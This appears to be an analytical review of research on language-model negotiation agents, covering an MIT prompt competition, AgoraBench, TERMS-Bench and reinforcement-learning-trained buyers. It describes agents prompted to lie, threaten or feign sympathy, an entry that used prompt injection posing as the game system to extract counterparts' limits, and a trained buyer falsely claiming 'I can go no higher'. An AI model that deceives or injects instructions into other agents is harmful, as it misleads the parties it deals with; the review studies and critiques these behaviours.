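The counterparts' ratings are close to a second measure of whether the negotiation ended in a deal, so they shouldn't be taken as evidence that agents enjoy kindness. Agents that scored 50 points higher on warmth received ratings 0.25 to 0.5 higher across all negotiations, but at most 0.02 higher among completed deals. Counterparts rated nearly every completed deal around 5.6 or 5.7, whoever they had dealt with.

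A separate check tested whether people would have given similar ratings. A model read transcripts of negotiations that people had taken part in and guessed the ratings those people gave. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.576 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

### What the correlation can't settle

Every agent met every other in the round-robin, so a warm agent can't have done well just by drawing easy opponents. Each agent also had almost 400 negotiations in each case of the final, so luck mostly averages out, and an agent's score reliably measures how well its prompt worked against these opponents.

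It is harder to tell whether warmth itself made prompts succeed, because entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written longer, clearer or more careful instructions. One entry, called Loser, only told the model to be the worst negotiator possible, and GPT-4.5 rated it 0 for both warmth and dominance. Entries like this make cold prompts look bad for reasons unrelated to coldness. A direct test would be to rewrite one prompt at several levels of warmth and change nothing else.

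The last column of the table, which covers only completed deals, may overstate how much dominance improves an agent's terms. A ruthless agent could drive off every firm opponent and close deals only with soft ones. Its average terms would look excellent, but a gentler agent might have got the same terms from those opponents.

Together, the two ratings explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation between negotiations in what agents gained. Much of the rest depends on the opponent. Because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played every agent, the benefit of warmth could be peculiar to that model. Instructions about negotiating style made little difference in Project Deal, a real market in which models traded on behalf of people.

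MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release for the version of the study in the journal PNAS, compares the result to the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Experts sent him programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and "nice" programs, which were never the first to betray, did best. The comparison is limited because niceness worked in Axelrod's tournaments for a different reason. The same two programs met repeatedly and could punish each other, while the MIT agents negotiated each deal once, and warmth helped them because it kept the other side negotiating. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and would keep negotiating even if treated disrespectfully.

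Among the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds, the average prompt was less warm and more dominant in the final, even though warmth had helped in the preliminary round and dominance hadn't.

### Warm prompts that call for lies

An agent can be warm and still lie. The Art of the Deal, an entry that scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, instructed its agent to lie about deadlines, make up facts, threaten and insult. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it. Because the prompt combined lying with open hostility, its failure doesn't show that lying itself is a bad tactic.

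Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth. Its prompt calls for endless thanks and praise, and has the agent act as if it had no interest in its own gain. The agent is also supposed to claim falsely that it runs a group of 21,000 people, many of them students who need furniture, and hint that it could send the seller customers in return for a free table.

Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, and did well on every main measure. The agent was instructed to act as a therapist who had ended up in a negotiation, listen closely, and agree with any criticism, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. Careful listening is good negotiating, because an agent that finds out what the other side needs can offer a better trade. Posing as a sympathetic listener to get the other side to reveal its limit is much closer to manipulation, and neither rating measures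 the difference.

### Thinking before speaking

The overall winner, an agent called NegoMate, prepared in writing before it made any offer. Its prompt used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the preparation in five parts. The agent first works out its role and ranks its goals. It then decides how much each item under negotiation matters. Next it sets a target range and a walk-away point. It considers what the other side probably wants and what each side knows that the other doesn't. Finally, it compares several strategies in a table and chooses one.

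In a rental negotiation, an agent that had done this would know before the first message which terms it could give up with little loss, and could offer them in exchange for the ones it cared about. An agent without a plan has to work this out while already making concessions. The prompt also told the agent to keep this reasoning out of its messages, since a counterpart who could read it would learn the agent's limit. Following that instruction means withholding information but does not require misrepresenting it.

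The agent earned the most points in the contract negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and only one agent got better ratings from its counterparts. Negotiation teachers have recommended this kind of preparation for decades, but people rarely do all of it, and nobody would repeat it before each of nearly 400 negotiations.

Because this is a single prompt, the result doesn't show which step mattered. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed reasoning steps from their prompts one at a time, some removals improved performance. The advantage may also have shrunk since, because GPT-4o-mini reasons privately only when prompted to, while many 2026 models have a built-in reasoning mode. In Sarker and colleagues' five-party game, GPT-5.4 Mini made far fewer bad agreements with that mode on.

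### Getting the limit by prompt injection

Another entry used prompt injection to obtain its counterparts' private information. It sent text that looked like an instruction from the system running the game, and in response many counterparts revealed the offers they were willing to make. If a counterpart then proposed anything worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that and waited for a better proposal. It took this question from a popular book on negotiation.

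The entry was among the best at claiming value. The organisers ranked it with the others and treated injection as a tactic specific to AI agents, which future theories of negotiation should cover. But their overall ranking also counted the counterparts' ratings, and on those the agent came in the bottom 12 per cent. MIT Sloan writes that the agent did very well in the competition, but Vaccaro and colleagues say the low ratings undermined its overall performance. They take the ratings to mean that counterparts found the encounters deeply unsatisfying. Since completed deals nearly always got similar ratings, a simpler explanation is that many of the agent's negotiations failed.

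Injection has little to do with bargaining skill. Suppose an injection gets the bicycle seller's agent to reveal that it would accept 40. The buyer can then offer 41 and wait, without judging the seller's patience, finding a useful trade or giving a reason. The injection has turned a game with private information into one where only the seller's limit is known. Walsh points out that the tactic wouldn't work the same way on people, who would probably see that the request was improper.

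The gain from injected text also depends on a fault in the counterpart. The attacker loses the advantage if the counterpart's developer trains it to ignore such text, or keeps the limit in separate software that approves or blocks each deal. An agent that has worked out what the other side values would keep its advantage. A tournament that allows injection therefore measures both how well agents bargain and how well they resist attacks. Both measurements are useful to a company that wants to send an agent into a real market, but a single ranking doesn't separate them.

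### Markets where the seller may lie

The competition's cases left entrants to decide whether to lie. AgoraBench, a benchmark by Oh and colleagues, has rules that explicitly allow lying in eight of its nine kinds of market. In each market, a buyer and a seller haggle over consumer goods. One is a plain sale, and in the other eight either side may misrepresent things such as the product's quality. Some of these eight add a further condition, such as a seller with a monopoly, payment in instalments or a seller with a bad reputation. Some markets have several products instead of one, so a buyer can switch to a cheaper substitute.

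The benchmark scores only the buyer, with a measure called MERIT:

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

- CS, consumer surplus, is (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost).
- NP, negotiation power, is (seller's first price − price) / (seller's first price − seller's cost).
- AR, the acquisition ratio, measures how closely the text describing what the buyer got resembles the text describing what the buyer wanted.

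The weights come from a survey in which 180 people compared pairs of negotiations and picked the better one. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit did. It would rank a negotiation that people preferred above one that they didn't about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for profit.

Suppose a camera costs the seller $300, the seller opens at $550, and the buyer would pay up to $500. At a price of $400, CS is 100/200 = 0.5 and NP is 150/250 = 0.6. If this is the camera the buyer wanted, AR is 1 and MERIT is about 2.14. A buyer who pays the full $500 gains nothing from the deal but still scores about 1.28, mostly for getting the right camera. CS and NP both depend on price, so when there is only one product, MERIT ranks completed deals exactly as price does. Its agreement with human preferences can therefore add information beyond price only where buyers choose between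 products.

The table gives the average MERIT score and, in brackets, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. The deceptive and monopoly columns are for single products, and the last column covers all nine markets.

| Buyer | Plain | Deceptive | Monopoly | All markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.41 (87%) | 1.34 (86%) | 1.14 (79%) | 1.25 (84%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.16 (77%) | 1.23 (74%) | 1.23 (80%) | 1.24 (79%) |
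| GPT-3.5 | 1.32 (94%) | 1.37 (90%) | 1.16 (81%) | 1.26 (89%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.20 (72%) | 1.39 (76%) | 1.35 (75%) | 1.38 (80%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.88 (62%) | 1.01 (66%) | 0.95 (62%) | 1.04 (70%) |

Monopoly hurt GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 but not the other three. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the five, did as well as GPT-4o overall. It also closed the most deals, which earns points under the formula even at a poor price. Oh and colleagues noticed clumsy play that doesn't show in the averages. One GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally agreed to $480. They report that feedback based on MERIT, given in the prompt or through further training, raised deal rates for several models.

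Four of the five buyers scored slightly better in the deceptive market, where sellers were allowed to lie, than in the plain one, though most of the differences are within the normal variation between runs. Perhaps the buyers saw through the lies, or perhaps the sellers seldom told any. MERIT can't distinguish these cases because none of its three parts depends on whether a statement was true. A buyer who pays a low price for a camera with a hidden fault would still get a good score.

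Counting lies means comparing each message with the speaker's private instructions. Researchers could do this with the transcripts that Vaccaro and colleagues have made available to them, much as others checked Cicero's messages against its recorded plans in Diplomacy. But a count from the competition would mostly reflect what the entrants wanted. To learn how often a model lies of its own accord, researchers should use a prompt that gives the role, the limit and the goal but leaves out tactics.

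Abdulhai and colleagues came close to this when they tested models in Deal or No Deal without any instruction to deceive. But their score reflects the effect on the listener's beliefs, not how often the model lies. A seller could score high without saying anything false, by mentioning another interested buyer but leaving out that this buyer has offered only 30. The score could also be close to zero for a seller who lies but isn't believed.

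## TERMS-Bench: measuring bargaining skill against a known opponent

Unlike the MIT competition, most tests pair a model with only one partner, often a copy of itself, so a good price may mean only that the partner was weak. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated a supply contract, and the buyer got 91 per cent of the surplus. The same model got only about 60 per cent when it bought from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A weak seller explains much of the first result, since Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the other two models.

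The share of negotiations that end in a deal can be just as misleading, because a player can raise it by giving in. A bicycle seller who accepts any price above her limit of 40 will close nearly every possible deal and earn very little. To measure skill, a researcher can calculate what rational players would have got in the same position, or replace the opponent with a program whose rules are known. TERMS-Bench, a Stanford benchmark from May 2026, uses such a program.

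### Why rational bargainers miss deals

Even a perfect bargainer doesn't close every deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a good costs the seller 0, and the buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller names one price, p. The buyer accepts if his value is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected gain is

p × (1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Half of all buyers then refuse, although nearly all of them value the good at more than it cost the seller.

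The lost deals are the less valuable ones. The half of buyers who accept the seller's best price have an average value of 0.75, so the average gain across all buyers is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If every buyer got the good, the average gain would be 0.5, so at her best price she achieves 75 per cent of the possible gains from 50 per cent of the possible deals. If she asked 0.1, she would close 90 per cent of deals but earn an average of only 0.09, about a third of what she earns at her best price.

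In this example, a different rule would save every deal. If the buyer named the price, he would offer just above 0 and the seller would accept, because he knows her cost. When neither side knows the other's limit, there may be no such rule. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules of trade can ensure that the good always goes to whichever side values it more, under these conditions:

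- Each side knows its own value but only the odds of the other's, and the two values are independent.
- The values can fall anywhere within two ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile.
- Each side pursues its own expected gain and can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

The bicycle sale shows why the last condition matters. One way to make both sides honest is to have the buyer pay the seller's limit of 40 and the seller receive the buyer's limit of 70, since neither can then get a better price by misstating their own limit. But the seller receives 30 more than the buyer pays, so somebody else has to supply the 30. Without that subsidy, the rules must block some worthwhile trades so that exaggerating carries a risk. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even the best rules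 allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, and they achieve 84 per cent of the possible gains.

### How far models are from the theory

Researchers had mostly compared how models bargain with how people do. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) compared models with what economic theory predicts for fully rational players, as GLEE also does for many of its settings. They concluded that models with very light prompting show high strategic capability that "qualitatively matches theoretical predictions". Results can match qualitatively by moving in the predicted direction, even if they fall far short of the predicted values.

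In Liang and Xu's game, the buyer is a shop that resells a product for 60 a unit, and the seller makes it for 30 a unit. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller considers the two equally likely. The buyer and seller have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which creates a surplus of about 2,160. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units, which creates about 960. A buyer with high demand therefore has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

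Delay reduces profits, as in GLEE's division game. The discount factors range from 0.4 to 0.9, and both players know them. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply given their beliefs, and the players update those beliefs by the rules of probability. In this equilibrium, a buyer who proposes first gets a deal at once. If the seller proposes first, a buyer with high demand accepts, and one with low demand makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts in round two. Reaching a deal takes 1.25 rounds on average.

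The table covers 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models played a copy of itself. Efficiency is the share of the maximum possible surplus that the players realised.

| | Deals | Rounds | Efficiency, ignoring delay | Efficiency after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
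| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Liang and Xu conclude that capability determines how much value the models create, but this is true only if delay is ignored. The flagship models chose better quantities but took longer to agree, and after the penalty for delay they did no better than the baseline models. Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7 per cent to 50.8 per cent because it needed 3.75 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, did best after the penalty, with 79.3 per cent.

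Whether delay should count against a model depends on the purpose of the test. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81 per cent of what it would be worth in round one, and with a factor of 0.4 it is worth 16 per cent. Software exchanges offers in seconds, so few companies would lose that much by waiting, and Liang and Xu therefore describe the discounted figures as a stress test. But the models' instructions were to maximise their discounted profit, so those that delayed agreement did fail at their task.

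The loss-making contracts are the more practical problem, and a deal rate counts them as successes. They come mostly from the two models that don't reason before answering. One side made a loss in 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason. In about four-fifths of the loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than the goods would bring in, which takes more calculation to notice than a price below the seller's cost.

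The division of the surplus fits Deng and colleagues' description of a qualitative match. The more patient side got the larger share, as in the equilibrium, but the models stayed much closer to an even split. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40 per cent of the surplus, compared with 13 per cent in the equilibrium. When the seller was much less patient, the buyer got 71 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the equilibrium.

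Liang and Xu also ran the games with only numerical offers and no messages. Efficiency before delay fell from 95.4 to 92.8 per cent and the deal rate from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, so the conversation helped a little. But since both players were models, we can't tell from the results which was at fault when a pair took too long. One may have made greedy proposals, or the other may have refused reasonable ones.

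### A program in place of the other model

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by having every model negotiate against the same program. Before each game, software draws the program's hidden type, which consists of a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model knows only its own limit. It plays as buyer or seller. In a third of the games, no price suits both sides, so the model should leave without a deal.

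Suppose a model is selling the bicycle, prices can range from 0 to 100, and the program is a buyer with a limit of 70. The program never pays more than that. If the model's price is within the limit in round k of ten, the program accepts it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where

g = 6d + u − 2(1 − √(k/10)) + h

Here d is the gap between the price and the program's limit, as a fraction of the price range, and u is the program's urgency. The last term, h, is the program's reaction to the model's recent offers, and this reaction depends on the program's stance. At a price of 60, d is 0.1. If u is 0.5, then g is about 0 in round two and the program accepts half the time. If the model's price is still 60 in round eight, the least reactive version of the program accepts 78 per cent of the time if its stance is conciliatory, 71 per cent if neutral and 60 per cent if aggressive. The model therefore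 gains by holding firm with a conciliatory buyer.

When the program makes a counter-offer, it moves part of the way from its last offer towards its limit. With the same urgency, a neutral buyer moves 26 per cent of the way (from 30 to about 40), a conciliatory one 36 per cent and an aggressive one 16 per cent. All of them concede less to a model that has been conceding quickly. Random noise keeps the model from working out the limit exactly.

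The program chooses its move first, and then a language model, GPT-5.2, writes a message to go with it. The program specifies the message's tone and posture, such as friendly and ready to concede, but the message can't change the price. The program has six versions, which differ in how they set prices and in what their wording reveals.

| Version | Pricing | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Depends mainly on hidden type | Reflects stance |
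| Taciturn | Depends mainly on hidden type | Neutral |
| Expressive | Reacts strongly to the model's offers | Reflects stance |
| Strategic | Reacts strongly to the model's offers | Neutral |
| Stochastic | Reacts moderately, with much noise | Weak and noisy clues to stance |
| Adversarial | Exploits concessions | Always tense and pressing |

Candid and Taciturn follow the same pricing rules, for example, so comparing a model's results against them shows what it makes of the wording.

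Because Zhang and colleagues wrote the program's rules, they can calculate the best way to play against it. Their reference player starts with the odds of each possible type, updates them after every move, and chooses its offers by working backwards from the last round. It also sees the tone and posture directly instead of inferring them from English. Unlike the models, the reference player knows how the program behaves, so part of a model's shortfall comes from unfamiliarity with the program rather than poor bargaining.

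### Thirteen agents that differ after the deal is done

Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 games. The table's first three columns cover the games in which a deal was possible. The overall share of the surplus counts failed negotiations as zero, so it equals the deal rate times the share per deal. Models also reported what they believed about the program's type. Belief error averages their mistakes about its limit, urgency and stance, with 0 being perfect. The last column gives the share of games with a serious violation, such as an offer beyond the model's own limit.

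| Agent | Deals | Surplus per deal | Surplus overall | Belief error | Serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 0.260 | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 0.271 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 63.3% | 61.8% | 0.228 | 0.6% |
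| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 98.2% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 0.237 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | n/a | 0% |

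The last row shows a simple program that gives up 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer. It closed as many deals as any model but got only 39 per cent of the surplus. Doubao closed as many and got 52 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 69 per cent from slightly fewer deals. On a surplus of 30, the gap between these two models is about 5, although both had nearly perfect deal rates.

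Accurate beliefs did not guarantee a good price either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but ranked ninth for surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and ranked fifth. This comparison is limited because the beliefs a model reports may not be the ones that guide its offers.

Almost no model agreed to a deal when no worthwhile deal was possible. GPT-4o-mini never broke its limit here, although it often accepted losses in Liang and Xu's game. This is probably because TERMS-Bench gives each player its limit as a number, while Liang and Xu's buyer has to calculate it from uncertain demand. In a commercial version of TERMS-Bench, where profit depends on the resale value and several costs, 33 per cent of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed lost money, which suggests that it often miscalculates a limit it has to work out itself.

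### Models did worse when the wording was informative

All 13 models got less of the surplus against opponent versions whose wording reflects their stance than against versions with neutral wording. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their play brittle.

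Part of this loss comes from how Zhang and colleagues designed the program. Its conciliatory version rewards firmness, so a model loses when it answers a friendly message with a concession. A person might concede something in return, or at least keep talking, as the counterparts of warm agents did in the MIT competition. The loss is good evidence that the models misread this program, but weaker evidence that they would misread people.

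The size of the loss also depends on the setting. In a version based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products, the eleven models finished in much the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the loss from informative wording shrank for all eleven, by a median of 4 percentage points, probably because a public reference price made them less reliant on the messages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses come from the agents and not from the invented prices, but that is too strong a claim for the loss from informative wording.

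To find out why models fell short of the reference player, Zhang and colleagues replayed games, first giving each model the exact odds of every possible type, calculated from the game so far, and then telling it the true type. For Claude Opus 4.7, the odds closed only 1 per cent of the gap. Knowing the true type took it past the reference player, which is possible because the reference calculation uses rounded values. For Grok 4.20, the odds closed 18 per cent of the gap and the true type closed most of the rest. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either, so its main problem was that it chose poor moves even with full information.

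Claude Opus 4.7 may have gained so little from the odds because frontier models can adjust their offers to a known fact but have difficulty adjusting them to a list of probabilities. A weaker explanation is that its own estimates were already good, since no frontier model's belief error fell over the ten rounds, and for some it rose.

### The objection that a program isn't a person

The program is much simpler than a human negotiator. Its decisions depend only on its type, the round and the offers, so it doesn't take offence or remember earlier games. Begging, which helped GPT-4 in Bianchi's games, wouldn't change its prices, and neither would a lie or a prompt injection. TERMS-Bench therefore tests how a model responds to messages, but not how well it persuades.

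Zhang and colleagues reply that they aim for diagnostic control, "not absolute realism". Real negotiations vary too widely for one opponent to represent them all, but a fixed opponent lets a researcher trace a poor result to the model. They based the program on features that researchers have studied in real bargaining, including first offers, concession patterns and time pressure. They claim only that the reference player is best against this program, and leave studies with people for later.

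This is a good defence of comparing models against the same program, and the score is suitable for training because a fixed rule computes it. But it doesn't show that the ranking predicts which model would bargain best with people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several frontier models and specially built Bayesian agents played the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, though other players often rejected these proposals. People and language models gained about the same in total, but the models traded more conservatively. An opponent can therefore match people's total gains without making or refusing offers as a person would.

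A direct check would replace the program with people given the same hidden limits. The researchers would still know the surplus in every game and could see whether Claude Opus 4.6 still got more of it than Doubao. But they would no longer have the reference player, because nobody can calculate the best way to play against a person whose rules are unknown.

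## Training a model to bargain with the price as its reward

TERMS-Bench tests models as their developers released them, but a researcher could also use such a score to train a model. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program calculates the reward from the result, such as the agreed price, so no person or model has to judge the conversation. In 2026, researchers trained models this way to act as buyers and sellers. One fairly small model trained as a buyer got much better prices than far larger models, partly by making false statements.

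### Advice from a critic

An earlier method left the model unchanged. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (2023), Yao Fu, Hao Peng and colleagues had two models haggle while a third, the critic, gave one of them advice. That player began the next round with the earlier negotiation and the advice in its prompt. Stronger models got better prices from round to round but also ran a higher risk of losing the deal. Weaker models either didn't understand the rules or couldn't act on the advice. Claude Instant, a small model of the time, had more trouble improving as a buyer than as a seller.

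*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* points out that advice in a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights.

### A buyer rewarded for paying less

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), the buyer was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. The seller was another copy of the same model, but the researchers trained only the buyer. The two haggled over real Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 for testing. Both saw the list price, but only the seller saw the product's cost and only the buyer saw the budget. On each turn, a player wrote private reasoning, a short message and a formal move, such as an offer or an acceptance. The buyer could send at most six messages.

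Software intercepted any reply in which the seller agreed to a price below its cost or broke the required format. Without the price limit, the buyer could have earned high rewards by confusing the seller into giving products away. The buyer could still exploit any habit that led the seller to accept a price just above cost, so the researchers go too far when they say that the buyer had to rely on "genuine persuasion and strategic concession".

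If the two agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. In one test, the product was a cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. A price of $30 earns 26 / 32.76, or about 0.79, and a price of $56 earns 0. A failed negotiation also earns 0. An offer above the budget or in the wrong format ends the game with a reward of −1. For some products the cost is higher than the budget, and any deal then earns −1, so the buyer does best to leave.

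The buyer negotiated over each product eight times, and the update compared these eight attempts with each other. This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In its usual form, each attempt gets the weight

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of the eight attempts earn 0.8, four earn 0.4, and two fail and earn 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the weights are 1.4, 0 and −1.4. The update makes every word the buyer wrote in the two best attempts more likely, and every word it wrote in the two failures less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every weight is 0 and the buyer learns nothing from them.

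The formula Lewis and colleagues used in 2017 also credited every word in a successful game, but it compared each game with the average of all earlier ones. Comparing attempts at the same product is fairer because it doesn't reward a buyer for having a generous budget and an easy seller. Each round of training covered 64 products and 512 negotiations, for a total of about 30,700 negotiations over 60 rounds.

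### Greed, deadlock and what came after

The untrained buyer bargained naively. It opened at $50 for the cologne. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered its entire budget and said so: "I'll offer $56—my max budget." The seller accepted, so the buyer gained nothing.

The researchers describe four phases of training. In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers, and its rewards rose. It stopped exceeding its budget within the first few rounds. Between rounds 12 and 20, its offers became so low that the seller often refused to deal. Negotiations got longer, the deal rate fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising because many failures offset a few excellent deals. From round 20 to round 30, the buyer opened a little higher and closed more deals. After round 30, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time the deal rate held at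 around 90 per cent.

The researchers attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion" because the buyer no longer lost deals by opening low and conversations grew longer. But their own breakdown shows that, where a deal was possible, conversations were shorter in the last phase than at the deadlock. A simpler explanation also fits the results: the buyer may have learned how low it could start with this seller and how quickly it then had to raise its offer. The researchers don't report a test that would separate the two explanations, such as keeping the trained buyer's offers but replacing its messages with a neutral sentence. If the seller still accepted the same prices, the buyer would have learned pricing rather than persuasion.

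### A small buyer against much larger ones

The main test used each of the 128 new products four times, with the same seller as in training. The table gives the average reward, the share of possible deals that the buyer closed, and its share of the surplus in those deals.

| Buyer | Parameters | Reward | Deals | Surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
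| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | not given | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | not given | 0.35 | 84% | 43% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 671 billion | 0.32 | 92% | 33% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 0.11 | 79% | 17% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

The trained buyer closed about as many deals as the best of the others, so nearly all of its lead comes from lower prices. Kimi and DeepSeek are more than 20 times its size. The untrained model is a good control for the effect of training, because the two models started out identical.

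The comparison with the larger models is less fair. The trained buyer had already negotiated with this seller about 30,700 times, while the larger models had never negotiated with it. GPT-5.4 may have been able to open at $10, but it had no information about whether this seller would tolerate such an offer. A fairer test would give GPT-5.4 a description of how the seller usually behaves, or transcripts of some earlier negotiations. Testing on new products doesn't remove the trained buyer's advantage either, because they come from the same catalogue, and a buyer that has learned how far costs usually lie below list prices can use that on all of them.

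The researchers therefore also changed the seller. In one test it was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, and in three others it was the original Qwen3 with an added instruction about its manner. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 as a buyer, and shows both figures where the paper's main text and appendix differ on GPT-5.4.

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward (deals) | GPT-5.4's reward (deals) |
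|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 (75%) | 0.18 (91%) |
| Qwen3, begging | 0.70 (77%) | 0.38 (89%) |
| Qwen3, insulting | 0.50 (73%) | 0.13 or 0.23 (64%) |
| Qwen3, refusing almost every offer | 0.12 (40%) | 0.00 or 0.03 (7%) |

The GPT-5.4 seller is the most informative of these because it isn't a variant of the training partner. Against it, the trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but the GPT-5.4 buyer's fell by more than half, which suggests that this seller is simply tougher. The trained buyer also lost more deals than before, while the GPT-5.4 buyer lost hardly any. The trained buyer's reward of 0.41 may be too high. The paper gives 0.41 as both the average reward and the share of surplus per deal, which can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the average reward is about 0.31. That would still be clearly higher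 than the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward, so at least part of what the trained buyer learned works on other sellers.

In Bianchi's experiments, feigned desperation won concessions from GPT-4, and a buyer that ignores a seller's begging is harder to manipulate. But the reward is based on the price, whether or not the seller's desperation is real, so a buyer trained on it learns to ignore real desperation too.

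### "I can go no higher"

In the published negotiation over the cologne, the trained buyer opens with an offer of $10 and the words "I'm really tight on budget". It then offers $25, and finally writes, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts. The buyer could have paid $56. In its private reasoning for the $30 offer, it notes that the seller's price of $35 is within its budget and describes $30 as a "strong pressure point".

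The buyer's claim about going no higher is misrepresentation. It seems to have worked, because the seller notes in its private reasoning that the buyer has capped its offer at $30. The buyer's opening line is vaguer, and the buyer probably didn't invent it, because its prompt includes a sample reply with the words "I'm tight on budget" and a request for a price of $10. The buyer doesn't claim to have a rival offer in this negotiation.

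One transcript can't show how often the buyer lies or whether training made it lie more. The untrained seller in the same conversation says it can't go below $30, although its cost is $23.24. The researchers track prices, deals, budget violations and conversation length, but they report no check on honesty. From their existing records, they could simply count false claims about the budget in the untrained buyer's 512 test negotiations and compare them with the trained buyer's.

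The reward doesn't penalize such claims, because it is calculated only from the budget, the price and the cost, not from the messages. Suppose the buyer reaches $30 in one negotiation by saying "I can go no higher" and in another by saying "I'd rather not pay more than that". Both negotiations earn a reward of 0.79 and get the same weight in the update.

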